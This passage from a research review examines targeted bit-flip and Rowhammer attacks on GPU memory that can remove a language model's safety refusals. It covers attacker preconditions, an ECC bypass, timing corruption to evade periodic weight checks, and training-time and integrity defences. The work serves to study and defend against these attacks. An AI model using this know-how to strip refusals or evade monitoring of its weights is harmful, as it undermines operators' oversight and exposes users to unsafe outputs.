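|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 320 | 235 | 2 | 69 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 320 | 315 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 320 | 197 | 120 | 58 |

Most of the flips did little on their own, even though a search had picked them out as dangerous. Gemma held up much better than the other two models. The researchers suggest it may have fewer of the unusually large activations that magnify weight errors, but they haven't tested this.

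Mistral looks far more fragile than Llama 2 by accuracy, but Llama 2 looks slightly more fragile by perplexity. Part of the reason is that the intact Llama 2 scored only 47%, so even a flip that reduced it to pure guessing would lower its accuracy by slightly less than half. Accuracy can therefore be misleading. After 60 of the 64 flips found by one search method, Llama 2's most probable token wasn't one of the four answer letters on at least 90% of the questions, yet only one of the 64 flips halved its accuracy. The score evidently compared only the four options with each other.

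The same 64 flips halved the accuracy of all three vision-language models built on Llama 2. The tests for those models required free-form answers, so guessing among a few options couldn't hide the damage. In the vision-language models built on Gemma, by contrast, only five or six flips from a single method had this effect.

None of the three base models has been post-trained to refuse, so their fragility to corruption of chosen bits is a general property of these networks rather than a result of safety training.

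### Comparing refusal with ability

Destroying general ability took fewer bit flips than defeating refusal, but this doesn't show that ability is more fragile, because the searches had different aims. In Llama-3-8B, Guo and colleagues brought MMLU accuracy to zero with one flip in the INT8 version, while Coalson and colleagues used 20 flips to defeat refusals in the FP16 version. Guo and colleagues accepted any damage that lowered accuracy, and many more kinds of damage do that than make a model comply with harmful requests and otherwise work normally, as Coalson and colleagues wanted.

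The number of flips needed also depends on how good the search for vulnerable bits is. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that flipped 500 sign bits in a Qwen model with 1.8 billion weights and left its accuracy on film reviews at 94%. Their own search reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with one flip. A better search might also defeat refusals with fewer than the 5 to 25 flips in *PRISONBREAK*, so that range is an upper limit on what these models require.

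Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that one flip is enough. They report that 91.2% of samples bypassed the model's safety training after flips chosen to produce harmful content. But average accuracy after these flips fell to 5.2%, compared with 57.3% after random flips. The models had collapsed and were writing hostile text, which is different from a working model losing its refusals. The paper also describes experiments in units of 500 flips, so it is unclear how many flips each result reflects.

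The evidence supports the claim that refusal can fail while accuracy barely changes, but it doesn't show that refusal is more fragile than general ability. A fair comparison of the two would take one model in one format, search equally hard for the bit flips that most damage each, and measure both refusal and ability after each search.

Coalson and colleagues' search rejected flips that did too much harm to ordinary answers, but the small loss of accuracy doesn't seem to depend much on this check, at least in Llama-2-7B. When they changed only the strictness of the check in that model, refusals failed about equally often at every setting. Average accuracy was 52.9% with the strictest setting and 50.3% with the loosest, compared with 52.2% in the intact model. The simpler search lowered accuracy by 15.5 points, but it lacked two other components as well as the check.

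Benchmark accuracy, however, captures only part of a model's ability. With looser settings, the model repeated itself more, but this barely affected its benchmark scores. Of the six benchmark tasks that the paper lists separately, only GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution. Its scores fell by an average of 5.6 points, compared with 0.8 to 2.8 points for the other five. The claim that accuracy barely moves is therefore truer of multiple-choice tests than of tests that require written reasoning. Coalson and colleagues suggest that GSM8K scores may also have fallen further because the text they used to check for harm to ordinary answers contained few mathematics problems.

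Other behaviours besides refusal can also change without much effect on accuracy. In the single-flip experiments on Llama 2, at least 14 of one method's 64 flips made the model favour the same answer on more than half of the MMLU questions, while its accuracy fell by less than a tenth. Refusal differs in that ordinary quality checks hardly test it. A benchmark of science and mathematics questions can detect a decline in those subjects, but a model that has stopped refusing answers the questions as it did before. An operator would have to include harmful requests in the check to notice the difference.

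## How bit errors reach a deployed model

Most tests of targeted bit flips assumed an attacker could change any bit of a model's weights. On a real machine, something has to flip the bits in memory while the model is running, and the hardware has to miss the error or fail to stop it.

### Accidental errors

Meta's 54-day training run on 16,384 chips stopped 72 times because error-correcting code (ECC) memory found an error that it couldn't repair. That is one stop per 34 years of running time on a single chip. At that rate, a server with eight of these chips would stop about once in four years, and the chance of a stop in any one month would be about 2%.

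The errors that ECC misses are the ones that threaten refusals, and they are much harder to count because the memory doesn't report them. No published study appears to give their rate for models in service. Suppose one error goes unnoticed for every hundred that stop a program. A company with 100,000 chips would then have about eight stops a day and one unnoticed error every 12 days. In Horvath and colleagues' simulations, between 3% and 14% of random faults in the bfloat16 weights of two very small models clearly weakened refusals. At those rates, one of the company's deployed models would become less safe between one and four times a year. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, since the one-in-a-hundred ratio is invented and some errors hit data other than weights.

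How long a model stays loaded also matters. On average, an unnoticed flip lasts half a day if an operator reloads the weights every night, but three weeks if the model stays in memory for six weeks.

Some operators run cards with ECC switched off, so flips go uncorrected. The ordinary server memory in Ko and colleagues' comparison had 0.07 errors per device per month. At that rate, a card without ECC would get one error about every 14 months. If each error flipped one bit of a 16-bit weight, one in 16 would hit the top exponent bit, or about one per card every 19 years. Graphics memory may behave differently, but for a single operator, the risk of accidental flips weakening a model's refusals looks small.

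### Rowhammer on graphics cards

Researchers had studied Rowhammer in the main memory of ordinary computers for a decade before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed it on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models. The researchers tested an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and found eight bits they could flip across four banks (separate blocks of memory). With error-correcting code (ECC) off, a single flip in each of five image-recognition models cut its accuracy to below 1%, in one case from 80% to 0.1%.

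ECC would have repaired all eight of those flips. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn it on. On the A6000, ECC can slow a model by up to 10% and takes about 6% of the memory, which gives operators a reason to leave it off.

Three attacks published in April 2026 targeted GPU page tables, which are more valuable to an attacker than weights. These tables, stored in the GPU's memory, record where each program's data is and so keep programs out of each other's memory. A program without special privileges can escape these limits by corrupting an entry in its own page table. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) used this method to gain access to all the main memory of the host computer, in about a minute on average. *GeForge* (Wan, Guo and colleagues) did largely the same. These two attacks work only if the IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts which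 main memory a GPU can reach, is off, which is the default setting according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), came from the Toronto group behind GPUHammer and worked with the IOMMU on. It gained full administrative control (root access) of the host and copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory. It also reduced the accuracy of other models to zero by altering one instruction in a shared mathematics library, without changing any weights. Like the other two attacks, it still needed ECC to be off. The team found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

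Hu and colleagues also tested 17 A6000 cards and induced bit flips on 16, so the card in Toronto was not unusual in being vulnerable. The number of flips ranged from 233 to 4,051 per gigabyte.

In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced so many flips that some fell close enough together to defeat ECC.

| Attack | Published | Flips per gigabyte on an A6000 | Main result | ECC |
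|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | 16 | Image models lose nearly all accuracy | Off |
| GeForge | April 2026 | 18 | Root access with the IOMMU off | Off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | 45 | Root access with the IOMMU on | Off |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | 758 | Access to all host memory with the IOMMU off | Off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | 114,488 | Root access | On |

GPUThor's flips were counted with ECC off. Each team counted flips on its own card, so part of the gap between attacks may come from differences between the cards. But the Toronto group also compared its oldest and newest methods on the same A6000. A page-table attack took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

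### What GPUThor achieved with ECC on

Two news reports disagree about how complete this result is, and the research paper supports neither. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack gained root access on four different cards, all with ECC on. *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), an article for the security company Kaspersky, calls the attacks unsuccessful and says the researchers couldn't demonstrate arbitrary code execution.

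Lin and colleagues tested an A4000, an A4500, an A5000 and an A6000. They rented the first three from a cloud provider that doesn't let customers switch ECC on, so they hammered those cards with ECC off and counted the flips that ECC couldn't have repaired. Across all four cards with ECC off, they found 387 places where two bits had flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three had. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips.

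The A6000 was in the team's own laboratory and was the only card they could test with ECC on. On it they recorded 94 errors that ECC detected but couldn't correct, and one that it miscorrected without stopping the program. In that case three bits had flipped, but ECC treated them as a single flip. It changed a fourth bit that had been correct and counted the result as a successful correction.

Lin and colleagues gained root access with both kinds of error. The miscorrected triple flip gave them control even with the IOMMU on. After a detected error, the GPU's programs kept running for about 10 milliseconds before the driver shut them down, which was long enough to take over a host with the IOMMU off. This version assumes that the attacker already knows the location of a particular record in the host's memory. Preparing the attack took about four days, and carrying it out took less than two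 minutes. Kaspersky's article is therefore wrong about the outcome, since a program with root access can run any code.

The evidence that an attack can completely defeat ECC, even with the IOMMU on, comes from one triple flip in one card. The demonstration also assumed that the attacker didn't share the GPU with another customer, so it shows that a program can take over the machine it runs on, but not that one tenant can take over from another. A GPU that only one company uses can still be at risk because, as The Next Web points out, downloaded models, software packages and AI agents can all run untrusted code on it.

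The attack is easier to use for disruption. On the A6000 with ECC on, it caused about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until a reset. The team estimates one such error every 20 minutes on the more vulnerable A5000. An operator would lose service, but the model's weights would be intact after the reset.

NVIDIA learned of GPUThor in April 2026 and published a security notice on 21 August. According to The Next Web, the notice advises customers to use ECC and the IOMMU together, monitor error counts and restrict untrusted workloads. A bulletin from OSG (2026) to its security contacts adds that the attack isn't listed in the public register of vulnerabilities and that an attacker must be able to run programs on the GPU. Monitoring error counts is of limited use, because Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors largely stops after a few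 thousand. They don't think a software patch can fully fix the vulnerability.

The team will present the work in The Hague in November 2026 and plans to release its code on 15 November. No independent group appears to have reproduced the ECC result.

### The physical test on refusal

None of these studies of attacks on graphics memory measured refusals. *PRISONBREAK* appears to report the only published experiment that used Rowhammer to remove a language model's refusals. In it, Coalson and colleagues attacked one model from each of their five model families on an A6000 with ECC off, using the older and weaker hammering method from GPUHammer.

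| Model | Bit flips | Attack success rate (ASR) | Change in general ability, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B-v1.3 | 19 | 91.2% | -2.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 20 | 81.1% | -2.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20 | 77.4% | -2.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25 | 70.4% | -6.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 24 | 69.2% | -2.4 |

General ability fell by 3.3 points on average, compared with 2.3 in the simulations on all ten models. The hardware weakened the attack but didn't prevent it. Qwen2-7B's attack success rate, for instance, had reached 93.1% when the team could choose any bit.

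The team found ten flippable bits in the part of memory it searched and reused just two of them for different weights. This is perhaps the most worrying detail, because a card with very few weak bits can still be usable for the attack. Every flip the team attempted succeeded.

The attack depended on several conditions:

- The attacker could run a program on the same GPU as the model. The two took turns on the processor while their data stayed in memory.
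- The attacker knew the model's exact weights and could search a copy for useful flips beforehand. For Llama-2-7B, the unrestricted search took about nine days on one GPU.
- ECC was off.
- The platform used a particular memory manager whose behaviour the attacker could predict, and it moved idle models out of GPU memory and back. Without this, two weak bits could not have served for about 20 changes.

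Each of these conditions is plausible on its own. Many services run public models, NVIDIA supports time-sharing a GPU, and some providers leave ECC off. But the attack needs all of them at once, so an operator can block it by changing any one that depends on how the machine is set up. Giving each customer a separate GPU would keep an attacker off the victim's GPU, and turning on ECC would have corrected the single-bit flips in this test.

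Using a private model would make the attack harder but not impossible. Bit flips found on a related public model sometimes also work on the private one, although the team showed this only in simulation.

No published test combines GPUThor's defeat of ECC with the removal of refusals, and the separate results don't show that the combination would work. After an ordinary double flip, ECC leads to a shutdown, and the operator then reloads clean weights. The triple flip that got through ECC left four bits changed in a fixed pattern, whereas Coalson and colleagues used about 20 separately chosen flips. A sequence of changes that ECC mishandles might also remove a model's refusals, but nobody has shown this.

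### Untested and resistant hardware

Vulnerability varies widely between cards, even with the same type of memory. The Toronto group found no flips on a mobile RTX 3080, an A10, an L4, an L40, an RTX 4090 or workstation cards from Ada, the generation after the A6000's Ampere. Hu and colleagues also found none on eight Ada cards. Both groups suspect the variation comes from differences in the memory's built-in Rowhammer protection, whose design manufacturers don't disclose.

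Most data-centre GPUs, which matter more for large models, use stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead of GDDR6. No published attack appears to have flipped bits in a GPU's HBM by hammering it. GPUHammer produced no flips on an A100, GPUThor produced none on an A30, and The Next Web reports that NVIDIA saw none on cards with HBM2e, a later version of the memory in the A30.

GPUThor claims only that the A100 would be vulnerable under certain conditions, though some coverage has suggested that it is vulnerable already. The A100's ECC is as strong as the A6000's, so it would also miss triple flips if someone managed to produce them there. The A100 can also confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, which would limit the disruption from errors that ECC detects but would not help with those it misses.

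Newer GPUs with HBM3 or GDDR7 have additional error correction inside the memory chips. Lin and colleagues expect that flipping several bits at once could get past it, and they cite an attack on ordinary DDR5 memory that did so. They did not test these GPUs. *GPUBreach* summarises a 2025 NVIDIA notice as suggesting that cards from the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations may all be affected.

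Failing to find bit flips is weak evidence of safety. In July 2025, the A6000 seemed to have about two flippable bits per bank. By August 2026, the same group had found more than 14,000 per bank on an A6000 because its method had improved. Better methods could also find many more flips in HBM, or HBM could be much more resistant, and the existing tests aren't enough to determine which.

Models that run from a computer's main memory may be easier targets. Coalson and colleagues say this memory is orders of magnitude more vulnerable than GDDR6, and other researchers have defeated ECC on it. But Coalson and colleagues didn't test refusals in models run from main memory. There appears to be no publicly known Rowhammer attack on a deployed language model outside the laboratory.

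### Easier ways to the same end

Someone who wants harmful answers for personal use doesn't need Rowhammer. They can download an open model and fine-tune it, which took Peng and colleagues only ten harmful examples and requires no access to anyone else's computer. Attacking a running model makes sense only when the aim is to corrupt somebody else's service or to misuse a model that isn't available for download.

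An intruder with root access has simpler options than flipping bits, such as swapping the weights for a fine-tuned version, changing the system prompt or switching off a safety filter. If they replace the stored file, the change also survives a restart, while bit flips in memory disappear when the operator reloads the model.

The attacker in *PRISONBREAK* is an ordinary customer on a shared GPU who can't open the model's files or change its settings. Flipping bits lets them alter the model despite these restrictions. An operator is unlikely to notice, because the stored file is unchanged and answers to ordinary requests look normal. The corrupted model keeps serving users until the next reload, though a check of the weights in memory could reveal the change.

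The objection therefore holds for an intruder with root access, but not for another user on the same GPU. However, GPUBreach lets such a user, also with ECC off, gain read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. That attacker could overwrite any number of weights with any values, instead of searching for 25 flips that the hardware allows. The attack would still start with Rowhammer, but the damage to the model would no longer be a bit error in any useful sense. Training a model to keep refusing after a few dozen flips would make it safer against accidents and the attack in *PRISONBREAK*, but would give it almost no protection against someone who can rewrite its weights.

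## Training refusal to withstand weight changes

Standard RLHF and DPO score a model only with its weights intact. To train refusals that survive corruption, developers would have to score it with altered weights as well. Let J(θ) be the ordinary training objective for a model with weights θ, where higher is better. A robust version looks for the θ that maximises

min J(θ + δ), taking the minimum over all changes δ in an allowed set

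Training then alternates between an inner search for the allowed weight change that does the most harm and an outer step that adjusts θ so that the model behaves better under that change. J has to reward useful answers to ordinary requests as well as refusals of harmful ones; otherwise, a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

What this protects against depends on the allowed set. Three are relevant here:

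- **Small changes:** every change whose length is at most some radius ρ. If g is the slope of J at θ, the worst of these is approximately −ρg/‖g‖, which takes only one gradient calculation.
- **Harmful fine-tuning:** every change that an attacker could produce with, say, 500 training steps. A developer can find examples by fine-tuning a copy of the model.
- **Bit flips:** every change that results from flipping at most k stored bits. A developer has to search for damaging combinations.

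Researchers have built several defences against small weight changes and harmful fine-tuning. Their main experiments include no bit flips, so whether these defences would protect refusals from bit flips is untested.

### Why bit flips are harder to train against

A model with 8 billion weights in a 16-bit format has N = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits. The number of ways to choose 25 of them is about

N²⁵ / 25! ≈ 3 × 10²⁵²

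Nobody can check every possible bit flip, and a gradient is a poor guide to the harmful ones because each flip is a separate jump, such as from −0.109 to −7,168. Small weight changes are easier to search, even though there are infinitely many, because neighbouring changes have similar effects, so a gradient leads quickly to a harmful one.

Searching for damaging bit flips is slow. Coalson and colleagues needed about nine days on one GPU to find a set for Llama-2-7B. Repeating the search at each of a hundred training steps would take that GPU about two and a half years. Developers could save time by reusing flips, since those found on an early checkpoint of Tulu 3 still worked fairly well on the final model. But a model trained against known flips may remain vulnerable to others, since the search in *SBFA* still found damaging bits after excluding the most vulnerable table of weights.

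A developer also cannot enlarge the radius ρ until the flips fit inside it. If the 8 billion weights are typically about 0.02 in size, setting them all to zero moves the model by about 1,800. The flip to −7,168 moves it by more than 7,000. A radius large enough to cover that flip would also include the model with every weight at zero, which no training can make work.

A radius of 1.3 covers a milder flip, such as one that changes a weight from 0.005 to 1.28. It also covers changes of the same length spread over billions of weights in the most damaging direction, which no small set of flips could produce. Even the shortest worst-case changes that Chen and colleagues tried ruined their models. Training against small changes can therefore be too strict, because it requires the model to withstand changes that flips can't make, and still not cover the largest flips.

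To protect against accidental errors, a developer could maximise the average of J over random bit flips instead of its worst value. Random flips take almost no compute to generate, but most are harmless, so training would rarely include the harmful ones.

### Training against small changes

Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, wanted to protect companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. They noticed that when some of this data is harmful, fine-tuning shifts the model's activations on the prompts used for safety training. Their method prepares the model for such shifts in advance. It minimises the loss on safe answers under the worst change ε to the activations, where the total length of ε over all layers is at most ρ. Each training step has three parts:

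1. Run the model on harmful prompts with safe answers, and calculate how the loss depends on each layer's output.
2. Run it again, adding to each layer's output the change that raises the loss fastest.
3. Update the weights using the gradient from the second run.

The method alters activations rather than weights, but a bit flip in a weight also shifts the activations passed to the next layer. For an input of 0.1, the flip from 0.005 to 1.28 shifts one output by 0.13, while the flip to −7,168 shifts it by about 717. The largest ρ Huang and colleagues tried was 10, so the method might help with the smaller flip but not with the larger one.

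In the main test, the team aligned Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples, up to 20% of them harmful and the rest about judging film reviews. On average, the protected model gave harmful answers to 46.4% of unseen malicious instructions, compared with 53.2% for a model aligned with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The protection lowered the rate by 9.8 percentage points when 5% of the examples were harmful and by 3.4 points when 20% were. Neither model was very safe, since even after fine-tuning on clean data the protected one gave harmful answers 42.4% of the time.

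The method lowered accuracy on film reviews by one point on average and doubled the time per training step. Huang and colleagues measured only about 0.11 gigabytes of extra memory, although *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a follow-up, calls the memory overhead significant. Huang's team tested the method only with supervised fine-tuning and lists as a limitation that it extends poorly to RLHF.

A later comparison found a much larger loss of ability. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 15,000 general instructions. Vaccine reduced harmful answers from 25.5% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the GSM8K mathematics score from 72.4% to 39.5%. Mathematics scores also fell in Llama-2-7B, though not in Qwen2.5-7B.

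Changing the weights themselves during training is closer to what a bit flip does. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, do this with a method called ShaPO, short for sharpness-aware preference optimisation. It minimises

max L(θ + ε), taking the maximum over changes ε of length at most ρ to a chosen part of the weights

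where L is the DPO loss or a similar one. To choose the part, the team trains a simple classifier to tell safe from unsafe answers by the last layer's activations. It then selects the 1% of small groups of weights, called value vectors, that line up best with the classifier's direction. At every fifth training step, the program moves these weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.

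The team chose to protect only a small part of the weights because the danger seemed concentrated. In a preliminary test, changes to fewer than 0.5% of the value vectors accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in loss. Protecting all the weights equally gave slightly worse results on unfamiliar prompts.

On four collections of unfamiliar harmful requests, ShaPO cut the average attack success rate of Llama-3-8B to 1.4%, compared with 22.9% for DPO. Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed for unreliable preference data, reached 2.1% without ShaPO, so most of the gain seems to come from Dr.DPO. Adding ShaPO to plain DPO lowered the average only from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one judge and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to another. Training time rose from 46 to 89 minutes. The paper reports no ordinary tests of general ability, so whether ShaPO reduces it is unknown.

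Yang and colleagues tested the finished models on new prompts and after training on mislabelled preference pairs, but not with altered weights. Their argument that ShaPO protects against weight changes is theoretical. If λ is the largest curvature of the loss and τ is the loss at which the model becomes unsafe, a change should be safe up to a distance of roughly

√( 2(τ − L) / λ )

The largest measured curvature was 9.5 with Dr.DPO and 6.2 with ShaPO. If τ − L stays the same, the safe distance is 23% larger with ShaPO. The larger distance could help against small errors, but the formula holds only near the trained weights, so it doesn't cover flips in the top exponent bit.

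### Training against fine-tuning attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, train a model against simulated attacks. Their method, TAR, minimises

a × E[ L_safe(attack(θ)) ] + b × L_keep(θ)

where E is an average over sampled fine-tuning attacks, L_safe measures how badly the attacked model behaves, L_keep measures damage to ordinary abilities, and a and b set the balance. To protect refusals, the team starts from a safety-trained model and repeats these steps:

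1. Fine-tune a copy for 64 steps to weaken its refusals.
2. Calculate the DPO loss on the copy, which is high if the copy no longer prefers refusing.
3. Apply the gradient of that loss to the original model, treating the change made by the attack as fixed.
4. Add a second gradient that keeps the model's predictions accurate on ordinary text and its activations close to their original values.

After 100 rounds of this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the team attacked the model with five kinds of fine-tuning. The ASR averaged 63.9% (the paper's text gives 61.7%), compared with 72.5% without TAR. TAR also lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 8.1 to 6.3 before any attack. This is a considerable loss of ability, and the model still answered most harmful requests after an attack.

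TAR was much better at keeping a model from answering questions about dangerous subjects. On a multiple-choice biosecurity test, where guessing scores 25%, the protected model averaged 35.2% after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model. The protected model's accuracy on other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Refusals may be harder to protect because a model that refuses can still have the knowledge it needs to comply.

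Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection varied when the attacker used learning rates or fine-tuning methods not used in training. Independent tests with a wider range of attacks were harsher. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open models, including five versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with extra defences. These defences included TAR; ReFAT, which simulates the removal of the refusal direction during training; and LAT, which trains against harmful changes to activations, much as Vaccine does.

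For each model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the score on a test of general ability by no more than 10%. Every model, defended or not, scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 after at least one attack. The harmfulness score also reflects how specific and convincing the answers are, so it isn't the percentage of requests answered. They also cite a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have broken the best defences within several hundred.

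These failures suggest that anyone who tests a defence against bit flips should search for new flips on the defended model instead of reusing flips from the undefended one. They don't show that the defences would fail against bit flips, because fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights together, while the attack in *PRISONBREAK* changed at most 25 bits. A defence that fine-tuning removes might still raise the number of flips an attacker needs, perhaps beyond what the hardware allows.

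TAR's procedure could also include bit flips. Its outer step treats the attack as a fixed change to the weights, so a developer could flip bits in the model copy instead of fine-tuning it. The slow search for damaging flips would remain the main obstacle.

### Restoring refusals after fine-tuning

Developers can also try to repair refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. Bach and colleagues do this by making harmful answers less probable while preserving ordinary ones. Their curvature-aware restoration maximises the loss on harmful answers, on condition that the loss on ordinary answers rises by no more than 0.1. The weight update is approximately

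H⁻¹ g

where g is the slope of the loss on harmful answers and H describes the curvature of the loss on ordinary ones. Suppose g is equally large in two directions, with curvature 100 in one and 1 in the other. The update moves 100 times further in the flatter direction, where it does less damage to ordinary answers. Computing H in full would take far too much work, so the team approximates it and updates only a small add-on set of weights.

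On ordinary harmful requests, the repair cut the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers from 25.5% to 3.0%, close to the 1.4% from before fine-tuning. The mathematics score was 76.5%, slightly above the original 75.2%, but scores on tests of toxicity and truthfulness stayed below their original levels.

The team argues that this happens because fine-tuning leaves the structure of safety in place. Across six models, the losses on individual harmful examples before and after fine-tuning had correlations of 0.77 or more, while the correlations for ordinary examples were much lower. But shifting all the losses by the same amount doesn't change a correlation. If fine-tuning made every harmful answer more probable by the same factor, and the answers were equally long, the correlation could be 1 even though the model had become much less safe.

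Bach and colleagues tested altered weights by adding random noise. In Qwen2.5-7B, the VISAGE score for the safety basin was 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, 28.8 with Vaccine and 56.1 after restoration. Some of this improvement must come from safer behaviour without noise, since restoration had already cut harmful answers from 24.7% to 1.5%. The team also reports that safety declined more slowly as the noise grew. This is encouraging for small random errors, but smooth noise is a poor approximation of a few bit flips that cause large weight changes.

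A developer can also restrict fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues, who described the narrow safety basin in *AsFT*, penalize weight changes perpendicular to the alignment direction. In tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat with up to 20% harmful data, this reduced harmful answers from 21.5% to 4.1% on average, with no loss of task accuracy. The penalty applies only during training, so it can't restrict how a later bit flip changes the weights.

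### Spreading refusal over more weights

If refusals depended on many weights, each contributing a little, corrupting one would matter less. Making a model larger doesn't seem to spread refusals out this way by itself, since chosen bit flips also defeated refusals in the largest models in *PRISONBREAK*.

Spreading the signal also helps only if no single weight can become enormous. Suppose a hundred weights of 0.01 together produce a refusal signal of 1. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit of a similar weight elsewhere can turn it into 655, enough to swamp the signal. In INT8, if the largest weight in the row is 0.01, one flip changes a weight by only about 0.01. An attacker would need about 50 flips to halve the signal, as long as the scale stays intact. They might need fewer if they could strengthen the tendency to answer instead, which is what Coalson and colleagues think their flips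 did.

Training with random noise might encourage a model to spread refusal across many parts, because it couldn't rely on any one of them. The available evidence isn't promising. When Huang and colleagues replaced Vaccine's worst-case changes with random noise, one setting gave 56.0% harmful answers and 73.8% accuracy on the film reviews, compared with 49.0% and 93.6% for one worst-case setting. They tested behaviour after harmful fine-tuning but didn't measure how widely the model had spread refusal, so the idea still needs a direct test.

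### Making refusal last beyond the first tokens

Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so another possible remedy is to train a model to refuse even after its answer has begun harmfully. Training can somewhat change how far into an answer its effects reach, as the staged version of DPO in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* did.

A model whose ordinary refusals have been restored may still comply with harmful requests when the start of its answer is written for it. Bach and colleagues supplied four opening tokens that weren't a refusal and let each version of Llama-3.1-8B continue. The attack success rate (ASR) was 47.4% for the original model, 78.4% after fine-tuning and 63.0% after restoration. When the restored model wrote its own opening, it gave harmful answers to only 3.0% of the same requests.

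Training a model to return to refusing after a harmful opening might stop an attack whose bit flips only change how an answer begins. But when an attacker supplies the opening, intact weights still compute the rest of the answer. A bit flip stays in place for every token, so it could also disable whatever makes the model return to refusing. An adaptive attacker would look for flips that both change the opening and prevent that return. The later flips in *PRISONBREAK* already seemed to improve the body of the harmful answer rather than its opening.

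Researchers could test the remedy by training two versions of the same model, one with standard safety training and one with deeper refusals, and searching each separately for damaging flips. If the version with deeper refusals needed many more flips to reach the same ASR, and its general ability was no worse, the extra training would have protected it.

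## Detecting and correcting corrupted weights outside training

Operators can also protect refusals without retraining the model. They can check that the weights in memory are still correct, limit how far a wrong weight distorts the computation, or screen the answers before users see them. These measures add to the protection from ECC and quantisation. ECC corrects isolated flips, although GPUThor defeated it on one card, and quantisation limits how far a single flip can move a weight.

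### Checking weights as they load

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short number called a digest. Changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same digest. A developer computes the digest of a finished model and signs it with a private key. An operator who downloads the model computes the digest again and uses the developer's public key to check that it matches the one the developer signed.

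Hashing a large model's weights is slow on an ordinary processor (CPU). *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, takes up to 26 seconds. If each weight takes 32 bits, the speed is about 0.25 gigabytes per second. At this speed, the 16 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B would take about a minute, and a 100-gigabyte model would take nearly seven. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also puts the time for 100 gigabytes at several minutes.

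Both teams therefore move the hashing to the GPU. Standard hashing works through a file in order because each step needs the result of the one before. A Merkle tree instead hashes the blocks of a file separately, then hashes the digests in pairs until only one is left, so thousands of processing units can work at once. Gan and Ghodsi's version checked models up to 269 times faster than their CPU baseline.

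A check at loading catches a tampered download or a damaged disk, but it misses any later changes to the weights. The attack in *PRISONBREAK* flipped bits in GPU memory after the model had loaded, so the file on disk never changed and its signature would have remained valid. Gan and Ghodsi's threat model covers only tampering that happens before the weights reach GPU memory. Spoczynski and Melara point out that if the CPU checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, someone could alter them on the way. Checking on the GPU would catch that change, but the weights may then stay in memory for weeks, and bits can still flip during that time.

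The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, an industry standard that Spoczynski and Melara discuss, lets a user confirm who published a model and that its files are unchanged. It doesn't verify that the copy in memory still matches those files later.

Protecting weights from theft is separate from checking them for corruption. Encryption and access controls stop outsiders from copying weights, but the attacker in *PRISONBREAK* didn't need to copy them because the models were public. A developer that commits to guarding its weights against theft may or may not recheck them during use, and might recheck them without disclosing that it does.

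Intel's Trust Domain Extensions can help by isolating a virtual machine and checking the integrity of its memory. Spoczynski and Melara expect a later version to extend this protection to GPUs, which would let their system prove that nobody had tampered with the check itself. On the hardware available when they wrote, their system offered faster hashing but could not provide that proof.

### Checking again during use

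Suppose an operator checks the weights every T minutes. Corruption that occurs at a random moment goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average and T at most, plus the time the check takes. If the model answers 100 requests a minute, it sends an average of 3,000 replies between the corruption and the next check when checks are hourly, and 250 when they run every five minutes. An attacker who can predict the schedule can corrupt the weights just after a check, so that the corruption goes unnoticed for nearly the full interval.

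*LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) argues that long intervals between weight checks can still be safe because Rowhammer is slow. It cites an earlier finding that an effective flip in GPU memory took about 30 hours per bank. GPUThor weakens this argument because its attack took less than two minutes once prepared, and checking the weights can't detect the preparation.

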